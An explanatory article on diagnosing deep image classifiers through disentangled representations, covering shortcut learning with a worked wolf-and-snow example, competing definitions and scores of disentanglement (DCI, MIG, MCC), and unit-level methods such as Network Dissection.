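# Using disentangled representations to diagnose what deep image classifiers have learned

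## Image classifiers, internal features and the meaning of disentanglement

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "wolf" or "bicycle". Most are deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings are adjusted during training on labelled pictures. To label a picture, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, which carry information about edges, textures, parts of objects and backgrounds. A single number often mixes several visual features. A set of these numbers is disentangled to the extent that separate parts of it carry different features. Researchers separate the features inside a trained classifier to find out what it relies on. For example, a classifier may label wolves correctly by using the animal's shape or the snow behind it, and one that relies on the snow will fail on a wolf in a meadow.

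### From pixels to class scores

The picture enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides a set of small pattern detectors over this grid. At each position, a detector multiplies the numbers in a small window by its own weights and adds them up. The sums form a feature map, which shows where in the picture the pattern occurs. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, explain that similar patterns turn up at different positions in images, so a detector that is useful in one place is likely to be useful everywhere. The next layer runs its own detectors over the previous layer's feature maps. Between layers, the network usually sets negative values to zero. At some points it also pools, replacing a patch of neighbouring values with their maximum or sum, so that a small shift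 of the object has little effect on the result.

A unit is one coordinate of a layer. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a channel, meaning one detector with its whole feature map; in other layers, it is a single neuron. A unit's activation is its value for a given picture, and the picture's representation at a layer is the list of all activations there. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the units of AlexNet, an early classifier, with a large set of labelled visual concepts. Colours and textures dominated in the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth, which has 256 units.

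The last step is a linear layer. Write h1, …, hd for the activations just before it. The score of a class is then

score = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + wd·hd + b,

where each class has its own weights w and its own constant b, all fixed after training. The class with the highest score becomes the answer. A direction is any weighted combination of units, treated as one candidate feature. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, but a feature such as "striped" could just as well lie along a direction that draws on forty units at once. The final layer gives single units no special standing: rotate the list of activations, rotate the weights in the same way, and every score stays exactly as it was.

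### What test accuracy leaves open

Developers normally split one collection of pictures at random, train the network on one part and report its accuracy on the other. The test pictures are new to the network, but they share the regularities of the training pictures, including accidental ones. If the wolves in the collection stand on snow, they do so in both parts. Snow is then a spurious feature, one that occurs with the class in the data but is not part of the object. The shape of the muzzle is a core feature because it is part of the animal that the label names.

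Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated the problem with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task. The network could classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the same score on test pictures that follow the same pattern. The network had learned location, and its performance dropped to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere.

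In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found the same result at full scale, with a cue that people can hardly see. They recompressed the training pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, using 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class at random and varied how often a picture received its own class's combination. As this tie between class and compression grew stronger, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same tie and fell on the original test pictures, slightly at first and then steeply. A test on pictures from the same source as the training data would therefore have ranked the worst models highest. The strong ties were artificial, and the natural association between JPEG settings and class in ImageNet is weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). Even so, the network trained on the original pictures picked up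 more of the compression signal than one trained with the association removed.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the validation pictures, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, often contain the same correlation, so this choice does not eliminate the versions that rely on it either. Reaching right answers through a spurious feature is called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender give the popular example of a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background.

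One remedy is to test on pictures that break the correlation, as Geirhos and colleagues did with their stars and moons. This only works for correlations that somebody already suspects. A researcher who hasn't thought of compression, for example, won't build a test set with scrambled compression settings. The training data may not help either. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, observe that if a spurious feature is present exactly when the core feature is, the data cannot be used to distinguish them. The trained network still weights the two features in some way, and that weighting can be inspected.

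### Shape and snow: a worked example

Take a classifier for "wolf" and reduce its world to two factors. A factor is a property that varies across images independently of how any network encodes it. Let a stand for wolf-like animal shape and s for snow, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let the class score be 0.6a + 0.8s. The network does not store a and s separately. It has two units, and they hold the mixtures

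u1 = (a + s)/√2 and u2 = (a − s)/√2.

Solving for the factors gives a = (u1 + u2)/√2 and s = (u1 − u2)/√2, and putting these into the score gives

0.6a + 0.8s = (1.4/√2)·u1 − (0.2/√2)·u2 ≈ 0.990·u1 − 0.141·u2.

The predictions are identical for every possible picture. Someone who reads the weights on the units sees a classifier that runs almost entirely on u1, a unit that responds to wolves and to snow alike. Only the separated form shows that snow outweighs shape. (The comparison of 0.8 with 0.6 is fair because both factors run over the same range.)

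| Picture | a | s | u1 | u2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Wolf on grass | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| Snow, no wolf | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.8 |
| Grass, no wolf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off at 0.7, the classifier finds a wolf in an empty snowfield and misses the wolf on grass. Suppose the collected pictures include only the cases in the first and last rows. Accuracy is then perfect, and u2 is 0 on every picture, so its weight has no effect on any test result. Changing that weight to +0.990 would make the score 1.4a, which depends only on shape, and changing it to −0.990 would make the score 1.4s, which depends only on snow. The sound shape classifier and the useless snow classifier differ only in the weight on a unit that is inactive throughout the test, so an inspection limited to the most active units would miss the difference.

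### Three meanings of "disentangled"

Whether u1 and u2 already form a disentangled representation depends on the definition of disentanglement. Almudévar and Ortega (2024) report in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that the field has no widely agreed definition.

The oldest of the three meanings in common use comes from Bengio and colleagues. They wrote that an image arises from light sources, object shapes and surface materials that interact in complicated ways, and that a good representation should separate these factors. They contrasted this goal with invariance, in which features discard whatever seems irrelevant. A disentangled representation keeps as much information as possible and represents the different factors separately. This difference matters for diagnosis because a classifier could not have misused snow if its representation had discarded it.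 Later authors simplified the idea to one factor per coordinate, so that a change in one coordinate corresponds to a change in one factor and leaves the others unchanged. Bengio and colleagues were less strict, and expected some factors, such as an object's position in space, to need several numbers.

Other authors reverse the rule, requiring a change in one factor to change only one coordinate. Two coordinates that both track only size satisfy the original rule but fail the reversed one. A single coordinate that tracks both size and colour fails the original rule but can satisfy the reversed one. Almudévar and Ortega give the usual names: modularity means that each coordinate captures at most one factor, compactness that a single coordinate captures each factor, and explicitness that the representation retains all the relevant information about the factors. Disentanglement scores differ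 in which of these properties they measure. The units u1 and u2 fail both rules, since extra snow raises u1 and lowers u2, and any change in shape also moves both.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from transformations of the world instead of coordinates. Their example is an object on a grid that can move sideways, move up and down, and change colour. Each of these transformations alters one aspect of the scene and leaves the rest as it was. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which responds to one group of transformations and stays fixed under all the others. For two groups acting on a representation with parts v1 and v2, the condition is

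(g1, g2)·(v1, v2) = (g1·v1, g2·v2),

with the further requirement that transforming the scene and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code. A subspace may have several dimensions, and it need not line up with the given coordinates. The definition is also relative to a chosen split of the transformations, and some splits are impossible. Rotations of an object about three axes, for instance, affect one another, so no representation can keep them in three separate subspaces.

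By this standard, u1 and u2 count as disentangled. Adding snow moves the pair (u1, u2) along the line (1, −1), adding wolf shape moves it along (1, 1), and neither movement changes the position along the other line. Wang and Jordan, however, use a sum and a difference of two features as their toy example of entanglement, because the possible values of one coordinate depend on the other. When u1 is at its maximum of 1.41, for example, u2 can only be 0, but when u1 is 0.71, u2 can be anywhere between −0.71 and 0.71. The two standards differ on whether the coordinates themselves have to be the separate parts.

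Individual units matter in Bau and colleagues' measure, which counts how many human concepts match a single unit. A concept here is a visual property that people can name and label. To test whether single units are special, they took the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places and applied a random rotation, which mixes the units much as u1 and u2 mix shape and snow. The rotated layer supports exactly the same classifications as the original if the next layer undoes the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. Trained units therefore match nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do. The alignment is only partial, and many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

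All of these definitions can fail, or at least need care, when factors are correlated. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a coordinate that encodes banana shape perfectly. It also predicts the colour yellow, because bananas are mostly yellow, and a definition that assumes independent factors would count this as mixing. They instead require that the coordinate carry no further information about colour once the shape is known. Wang and Jordan use a causal definition, which allows disentangled features to correlate as long as neither causally affects the other. This matters for diagnosis because a spurious feature is by definition correlated with its class, so correlated factors are the normal case. For example, a direction that encodes only snow will still predict wolves in any collection where wolves stand on snow.

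Separate directions for shape and snow somewhere in the representation are enough to diagnose a classifier. Whether those directions coincide with single units affects how hard they are to find. A representation is disentangled if its separate parts each carry one factor or concept, and axis-aligned if those parts are also single units.

### Building a disentangled model or analysing an existing one

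Much of the early work aimed at networks that learn disentangled representations from the start. Higgins and colleagues trained one on pictures of their grid world and obtained coordinates that roughly followed horizontal position, vertical position and colour. This approach has two drawbacks as a way to diagnose a classifier. First, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, forcing a classifier's middle layers to represent separate object parts sometimes lowers its accuracy. Second, retraining produces a different classifier, whose disentangled features are poor evidence about the one already in use.

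Zhang and colleagues therefore left the trained classifier unchanged and attached a second network, called an explainer. It converts the activations of one layer into maps of object parts, then reconstructs the activations of later layers from those maps to check that little information has been lost. The reconstruction also needed an additional track for textures and other material that object parts could not represent. Training encouraged the explainer to use this track sparingly but did not prevent its use. Snow is largely texture, so the kind of spurious feature one is looking for could pass through this track without being explained.

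Disentanglement has since also become a standard term for analysis done after training. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as converting activations that mix several concepts into components that each represent one concept. A prominent tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary can contain more features than the layer has units, which matters if, as the superposition hypothesis holds, networks store features in overlapping directions. Cirillo and colleagues caution that the dictionary may not contain the concept one wants to examine.

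### The steps of a diagnosis

Cirillo and colleagues treat separated features as possible causes of a network's behaviour, to be tested by intervening on the activations. A full diagnosis of a classifier has a few more steps, which the wolf example can illustrate.

1. **Separate the features.** Find directions that each carry one factor. Here these are (u1 + u2)/√2 and (u1 − u2)/√2.
2. **Name them.** Look at the pictures that activate each direction most, or compare its activations with labelled examples. One direction follows animal shape and the other follows snow.
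3. **Measure their use.** A network can represent a feature and give it no weight in the decision. In this case the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so for a wolf on snow the snow supplies 0.8 of the total score of 1.4.
4. **Flag the suspect ones.** This takes knowledge of the task, which the network cannot supply. Snow is spurious for "wolf" and would be a core feature for "ski slope".
5. **Test by intervention.** Remove the suspect feature and observe how the output changes, a procedure known as ablation. Without the snow direction, the score for a wolf on snow drops from 1.4 to 0.6, below the cut-off of 0.7. Removing the unit u1 instead would bring the score to 0, because shape and snow would both go with it, and nobody could tell from the result which of them the classifier had needed.

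## Scoring a representation against known factors

The wolf example gives the formulas for u1 and u2, so anyone can check by hand that both units mix shape and snow. A trained network comes without such formulas, but researchers can compare its activations with the true values of the factors, picture by picture. For this they need pictures whose factors they know exactly, such as computer-drawn ones, where the drawing program sets every factor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, used one such collection, dSprites, in which each picture shows a single flat shape. It covers all 737,280 combinations of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions.

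Most scores of this kind come from research on networks that learn to compress or generate images. But they work just as well for a classifier layer, because calculating them requires only a table of activations and a table of factor values.

### The DCI scores

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposes three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They correspond respectively to the modularity, compactness and explicitness that Almudévar and Ortega distinguish. For a layer with D units and pictures with K factors, the calculation is as follows.

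1. **Record the data.** For each picture, note the activations c1, …, cD and the true factor values z1, …, zK.
2. **Predict each factor.** Train one regressor (a model that predicts a number) per factor, and give it the activations of all the units.
3. **Collect the importances.** Let Rij be the importance of unit i for predicting factor j. In a linear regression, this is the size of the unit's weight, ignoring its sign, after rescaling all units and factors to the same variance. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it depends on how often the trees split on that unit.
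4. **Normalise each row.** Divide every entry by its row total, Pij = Rij / (Ri1 + … + RiK), so that each unit's importances add up to 1.
5. **Subtract the entropy from one.** Entropy measures how evenly a row is spread over the factors. The unit's disentanglement is

Di = 1 + Σj Pij·logK Pij,

which is 1 if the unit matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.

6. **Average over the units.** Weight each unit by its share of all the importance in R. A unit that helps to predict nothing then has almost no effect on the result.

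Completeness repeats steps 4 and 5 by column. It divides each entry by its column total, uses a logarithm of base D, and gives a factor a score of 1 if a single unit supplies everything needed to predict it. Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error, so lower is better. *DCI-ES* (2022) uses one minus the error instead, so higher is better.

With two factors, the logarithm has base 2 and the possible rows are easy to compare:

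| Normalised row | Entropy | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the shape-and-snow mixture. Recovering either factor takes both units, with weights of the same size (0.71). If shape and snow vary independently and by the same amount, both rows and both columns of R normalise to (0.5, 0.5), so disentanglement and completeness are 0. The prediction error is also 0, because the two units together determine both factors exactly. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues point out in *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) that rotating any perfectly disentangled representation lowers its scores like this, even though the factors still lie along separate directions. A representation with a low DCI score is therefore not axis-aligned, but it may still be disentangled.

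In the middle row, a unit with a tenth of its importance on the wrong factor loses almost half its score because the entropy is so steep. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to this. It argues that a unit that reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly should score high, but gives an example of such a representation with a DCI score of only 0.6.

The scores also depend on the choice of regressor. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot with five independent factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. They then scored several networks that compress pictures into ten numbers or generate pictures from ten numbers. The β-VAE scored 0.66 for disentanglement with a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights towards zero, and 0.90 with a random forest. A plain variational autoencoder, the same network with less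 pressure to keep its numbers independent, scored 0.67 and 0.86, so changing the regressor changed which network scored higher. Two published DCI scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same kind of regressor. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for instance, uses a third kind, gradient-boosted trees, with 10,000 training and 5,000 test pictures.

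The teapot results also show why low completeness is not always a fault. For the β-VAE with the random forest, completeness was 0.97 for blue but 0.28 for the horizontal viewing angle. An angle runs in a circle, so a single number representing it has to jump between 359 and 0 degrees, whereas a pair such as its sine and cosine changes smoothly. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that disentanglement matters more in practice than completeness, since many useful factors need several numbers.

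### Mutual information gap and mean correlation coefficient

Chen and colleagues wanted a score that needs no trained regressor. They start from the mutual information I(c; z), which measures how much uncertainty about factor z disappears once one knows the activation c. It lies between 0 and H(z), the total uncertainty about the factor. For each factor zk, take the unit with the highest mutual information, c(1), and the one with the second highest, c(2). The mutual information gap (MIG) is

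MIG = (1/K) Σk [I(c(1); zk) − I(c(2); zk)] / H(zk).

The mutual information gap is high when, for each factor, one unit carries nearly all the information about it and no other unit carries much. It is therefore closer to a measure of completeness than of disentanglement. Carbonneau and colleagues note that the formula doesn't check whether the best unit for one factor also carries information about another.

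The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses ordinary correlations. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes the steps: calculate the correlation between every factor and every unit, find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and average over the pairs. With d factors and d units, *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) gives the formula as

MCC = maxπ (1/d) Σj |corr(zj, cπ(j))|,

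where π runs over all possible pairings. The score is high when each factor has its own unit that rises or falls with it in nearly a straight line. Whatever else that unit responds to matters only so far as it weakens this correlation.

### Where the scores disagree

The three approaches can give very different results for the same units. Suppose that shape a and snow s are independent, and that each is 0 in half of the pictures and 1 in the other half. The following table gives the scores of five small representations, with DCI computed using a linear regressor.

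| Units | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | MIG | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a + s)/√2 and (a − s)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| a + s/2 and a/2 + s | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.89 |
| a, a, s and s | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| a + s/2 and pure noise | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

In the third row, each unit carries mainly one factor and half as much of the other. The MCC of 0.89 suggests near success, but the disentanglement score of 0.08 suggests failure. The low score is the safer guide for diagnosis, because the first unit, if labelled "wolf shape", would still activate at half strength on an empty snowfield.

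The fourth row is the opposite case, where each unit encodes only one factor but each factor has two copies. The best unit and the runner-up are then equally informative, so the gap is zero. Carbonneau and colleagues tested this case with four factors and eight units, and found a DCI disentanglement of 1.0 and a MIG of 0.0. Completeness was 0.7 with a random forest but 1.0 with a lasso, because the lasso didn't use the redundant copies. (The 0.5 in the table assumes that the regressor uses both copies equally.) Duplicates are a nuisance when finding out what a classifier relies on, because one has to remove both copies to remove the feature, but they don't make either unit harder to interpret.

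The last row has a perfect MIG even though the only informative unit encodes both factors. No other unit is informative about either factor, so both gaps are as large as they can be.

These are extreme cases, but the scores also disagree on trained networks. Carbonneau and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 36 settings on each of two collections of object pictures and ranked the resulting networks by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores put the networks in roughly opposite orders. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) also reports systematic disagreement in a much larger comparison.

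### Testing the scores themselves

A trained network may score low because of a fault in the network or in the score itself. To remove this ambiguity, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, used a formula instead of a trained network. They drew factor values from a chosen distribution and calculated the "activations" from those values, so they knew in advance whether the result was clean, mixed, incomplete or random. A typical experiment had five factors and 1,000 samples, repeated with five random seeds. They wanted a score to stay the same when only the correlation between factors changes, to drop only when a representation loses information, to be unaffected by harmless extra units, and to be near zero for random numbers. No score they tested met all four requirements.

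**Correlated factors.** Take the mixture a + s/2 and a/2 + s again, and let wolves appear on snow more and more often. If a and s have the same variance and correlation ρ, the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive becomes, for two factors,

MCC = (1 + ρ/2) / √(1.25 + ρ).

The MCC is 0.89 at ρ = 0, 0.99 at ρ = 0.9 and almost 1 at ρ = 0.99. The units are exactly as mixed as before, but shape and snow are now so strongly correlated that the mixture correlates almost perfectly with either. In their simulations, MCC reached 0.97 for a mixed representation. The size and even the direction of the distortion depend on the mixture. For u1 and u2, MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.53 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.99, because the difference between shape and snow becomes nearly uncorrelated with both.

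MIG has the reverse problem. With perfectly clean units, it fell from about 0.8 for independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. When wolves usually stand on snow, the snow unit is also informative about wolf shape, so the gap between the two most informative units narrows even though each still encodes a single factor. DCI disentanglement separated clean representations from mixed ones, but it dropped close to zero even for moderate mixing, so it is of little use for telling a slightly mixed representation from a thoroughly mixed one.

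**Predictability mistaken for disentanglement.** The problem with MIG is part of a wider one: a regressor can often predict a factor from a unit that encodes something else, and the scores count this as evidence about what the unit encodes. Suppose the brightness of the ground is a fixed function of the amount of snow, and a representation has one clean unit for each. A tree-based regressor can predict brightness equally well from either unit, so it may assign importance to both, which lowers DCI disentanglement below 1. Joshi and colleagues prove this for the case where one factor is the cube of another. A linear regressor avoids the problem in that case because it can predict each factor exactly from its own unit, without using the other.

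When one factor predicts another, a representation can also look better than it is. Joshi and colleagues include R², the share of a factor's variance that a regressor explains, as a measure of informativeness. If a classifier layer encodes wolf shape but nothing about snow, and the two factors have a correlation of 0.9, a linear regressor explains 81 percent of the variance in snow from the shape unit alone. The average R² over both factors is then about 0.9, and someone looking for spurious features could easily conclude that the layer represents snow. DCI disentanglement may not reveal the omission either. Joshi and colleagues show that, with independent factors and enough samples, it approaches 1 for a representation that drops some factors but encodes the rest cleanly.

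Their checklist recommends R² when factors are correlated, because correlation affected it least. But R² cannot replace the other scores, because it measures whether the information is present, not whether it is separated. For example, the mixture u1 and u2 has a perfect R² because a linear regressor can undo the mixing.

**Sample size.** Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 50 to 5,000. MCC stabilized by about 100 samples in most settings. R², DCI disentanglement, MIG and two newer scores, InfoM and T-MEX, needed roughly 500 or more, and MIG produced no value with 50. Synthetic datasets can easily meet this requirement, but using these scores on photographs requires at least 500 images labeled with every factor under study.

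A score can settle quickly and still be wrong. MCC is particularly prone to this because it searches for the best match among all units, and with enough units some will correlate with a factor by chance. With only two samples per unit, random numbers got an MCC of about 0.83. Joshi and colleagues therefore advise at least ten samples per unit. Their own approximation for the chance level, √(2·ln m / n) with m units and n samples, suggests that this rule is too strict for wide layers. For 256 units, as in AlexNet's fifth layer, and 1,000 pictures, it gives only 0.11, although the approximation came out too low in their small-sample tests. They also recommend a more direct check, which is to calculate every score for random numbers of the same size and report it next to the real one. This is worthwhile for DCI as well, because Carbonneau and colleagues found that the lasso version gave pure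 noise a disentanglement score above 0.3.

### From sprites to photographs

Photographs are harder to score than sprites because their factors are correlated and nobody has labelled all of them. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) note that foregrounds tend to appear with particular backgrounds, and keyboards with monitors. They add that most disentanglement scores assume uncorrelated factors. Eastwood and Williams limited their framework to synthetic data.

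Joshi and colleagues built their representations by formula and did not test discrete factors, such as whether a picture contains snow, so their exact numbers may not carry over to trained networks. But there is evidence that trained networks can score high while mixing correlated factors. For *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models, many on computer-drawn pictures in which they had deliberately correlated two factors. For one group of 180 models, these factors were object size and viewing angle. Even the model with the best DCI score in that group mixed size and angle in two of its units.

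Averaging makes such a result possible. Suppose there are six factors and six equally important units, of which four encode a single factor each and two carry equal parts of shape and snow. Each mixed unit scores 1 − log6 2 = 0.61, because it is still free of the other four factors, and the overall disentanglement is 0.87. The score is high even though the representation mixes the two factors that a wolf classifier might confuse. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting results for each factor separately, which would expose the problem. Looking at the matrix R, as Träuble and colleagues did, would also expose it.

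Changes in a score are just as hard to interpret. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a DCI score of 0.84 for a new training method on independent factors and about 0.80 with up to three pairs of them correlated, and presents the small drop as a sign of robustness. The method may be robust, but the drop is weak evidence about whether the features became more mixed, because the scores varied by up to 0.1 between training runs and correlation can affect a score even when the representation stays the same.

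Missing labels cause a different kind of error. Carbonneau and colleagues scored a perfect representation of eight factors using only some of those factors. DCI and MIG correctly stayed at their maximum, since the representation had not changed. But this tolerance is a drawback for diagnosis. If a unit responds to both horse shape and a photographer's watermark, and nobody has labelled the watermarks, the matrix R has no column for them. The unit's row then shows importance for horse shape alone, and its disentanglement is 1. These scores are therefore most likely to miss spurious features that nobody has thought of.

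Funke and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for correlation between factors. They assign each factor its own part of the representation, learn to read the factor from that part on correlated data, and then test the readings on data with a different correlation. In a worked example with two noisy factors and a training correlation of 0.8, ordinary regression explained 91.9 percent of the variance on similar data but only 87.6 percent on uncorrelated data, because it had used each factor as a clue to the other. Forcing the two parts to be statistically independent lowered these figures to 69.8 and 65.0 percent, because if shape and snow are correlated in the pictures, accurate readings of them must be correlated too. The best solution required independence only after fixing the true value of one factor, much like Almudévar and Ortega's condition for banana shape and colour, and it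 explained 90.9 percent on both kinds of data.

This test comes closer to what a diagnosis needs, since a measure of snow should not change just because the wolves disappear. It also requires labels for both factors and pictures that show one without the other. Researchers who work with photographs more often label a broad set of visual concepts and check how well individual units match them, without trying to list every factor behind a picture.

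## Matching single units to visual concepts

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) treats every convolutional unit as if it were a detector for some visual concept. It measures how much the image regions where the unit is most active overlap with the regions people have marked as showing that concept. The method requires only a large set of images with pixel-level labels.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

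Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"). It covers 1,197 concepts, grouped into scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

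For each unit, the procedure is as follows.

1. **Record the activations.** Run every Broden picture through the network and keep the unit's feature map.
2. **Set a threshold.** Find the value T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all pictures. Each unit has its own T, so a unit with generally large activations gains no advantage.
3. **Enlarge the map.** A feature map is much coarser than the picture, so fill in values between neighbouring positions until the map is as fine as the labels.
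4. **Draw the mask.** The unit's mask M consists of all pixels where the enlarged map reaches T.
5. **Score the overlap.** For a concept whose labelled pixels are L, calculate the intersection over union,

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

where both sums run over all pictures with at least one label of the same type, such as a texture or an object.

6. **Assign a label.** If the highest score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. The result for the whole layer is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that have at least one unit. Ten dog units add only one to this count.

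Suppose that a unit's mask is empty except in three pictures of 100 pixels each, and that no other picture contains snow or a wolf.

| Picture | Mask | Snow | Mask on snow | Wolf | Mask on wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 12 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| Ski slope | 2 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| White van | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 90 | 12 | 15 | 2 |

The union is the mask plus the concept minus their overlap, so the intersection over union is 12 / (20 + 90 − 12) = 0.12 for snow and 2 / (20 + 15 − 2) = 0.06 for wolf. Both scores exceed 0.04, so the unit qualifies as a detector for both concepts. The method keeps only the higher score and labels the unit "snow". This label omits the wolf and the van, even though the van accounts for 30 percent of the mask.

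A cut-off of 0.04 is strict for common concepts, because the small mask makes high scores hard to reach, but lenient for rare ones. If a concept covers an eighth of all pixels, as sky might, a mask of 0.5 percent that lies entirely on sky scores only 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04. If the concept also covers 0.5 percent of the pixels, a unit passes with only about 8 percent of its mask on the concept. (Both figures assume that the unit is equally active in all the pictures that enter the sum.) Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This is reassuring for their main purpose, comparing networks, but less help in finding out what a particular unit does.

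### Checking the labels against human judgement

Bau and colleagues tested whether the labels make sense to people by showing raters 15 pictures per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asking whether a given phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units for an earlier study. At the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places, raters found 71 percent of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91 percent of the human ones. At the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, because Broden has few labels for the simple colours and patterns that matter at that layer.

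These percentages cover only the units that people could describe, which were 194 of 256 at the last convolutional layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, breaks the 194 down by type, including 114 objects, 23 textures and 12 colours. It also gives examples of disagreement between people and the method. Raters described one unit as "windows" where the method labelled it "chequered", and another as "horizontal lines" where the method labelled it "crosswalk". Such near misses matter in a diagnosis. If a street classifier relies on horizontal lines, a picture of window blinds may mislead it, and nobody would expect this from a unit labelled "crosswalk".

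The vocabulary is another limit. Bau and colleagues note that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept that people would recognise but Broden doesn't contain. This could well happen to a unit that detects watermarks. *Natural language descriptions of deep visual features* replaces the fixed list with free-text descriptions of each unit, written by a trained model. Audits using these descriptions found units sensitive to human faces in networks whose training pictures had been designed to obscure faces.

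### What the rotation test establishes

The rotation test contradicts earlier reports that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If those reports were right, almost any direction would match some concept, and labelling single units would tell us little about how the network organises its features. Instead, 80 percent of the unique detectors disappeared after the rotation. When Bau and colleagues rotated the layer gradually, the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew.

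But the test compares units only with random directions, and a random direction in this layer mixes all 256 of them. Some combination of two or three units might match "snow" better than any single unit does, and the test would not detect it. The count also doesn't measure how pure a unit is. The mixture u1 from the wolf example could count as a snow detector even though it responds just as strongly to wolf shape. Since accuracy is the same before and after the rotation, the number of readable units is not evidence of whether the classifier relies on core or spurious features, and a network that labels wolves by the snow might have an excellent snow unit.

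### Changing one unit at a time

With Network Dissection, researchers start from pictures and look for active units. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, did the reverse by changing one unit and examining how the picture would have to change with it. They studied ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, at its penultimate layer, whose 2,048 units feed directly into the class scores.

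They used an image generator that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. They generated 5,000 pictures for each of several classes, recorded the classifier's activations for each picture, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the code from the activations. They could then raise or lower a single unit's activation, convert the altered activations into a code, and generate the matching picture. A second model outlined nine parts of the animal or object, such as legs, ears and eyes, and measured how the size, brightness and shape of each part had changed.

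A score for each unit then summarised whether the change was confined to one part. For a list x of changes in k parts, it is

s = (√k − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With nine parts, a unit that changes only the ears scores 1, and one that changes all nine equally scores 0. A unit that changes ears and legs equally still scores 0.79, so only values very close to 1 indicate a single part.

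Across several dog breeds, a few units scored very high, such as those for long legs or larger ears, and most scored lower. When Wehrheim and colleagues grouped the units by their effects, some groups involved a single body part and others combined several. Snout, ears and head overlapped especially. Part of this overlap may come from dog anatomy rather than the classifier, since a change in the head usually moves the ears too.

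They also passed the altered pictures back through the classifier. Several units shifted the probability of a breed by more than 0.15 on average. One of these affected most of the breeds in the test. It visibly changed colour and snout length, and could change the predicted breed. But the probability of "Border Collie" did not depend strongly on any single unit. Inspecting single units might thus explain one class well and reveal very little about another class of the same network.

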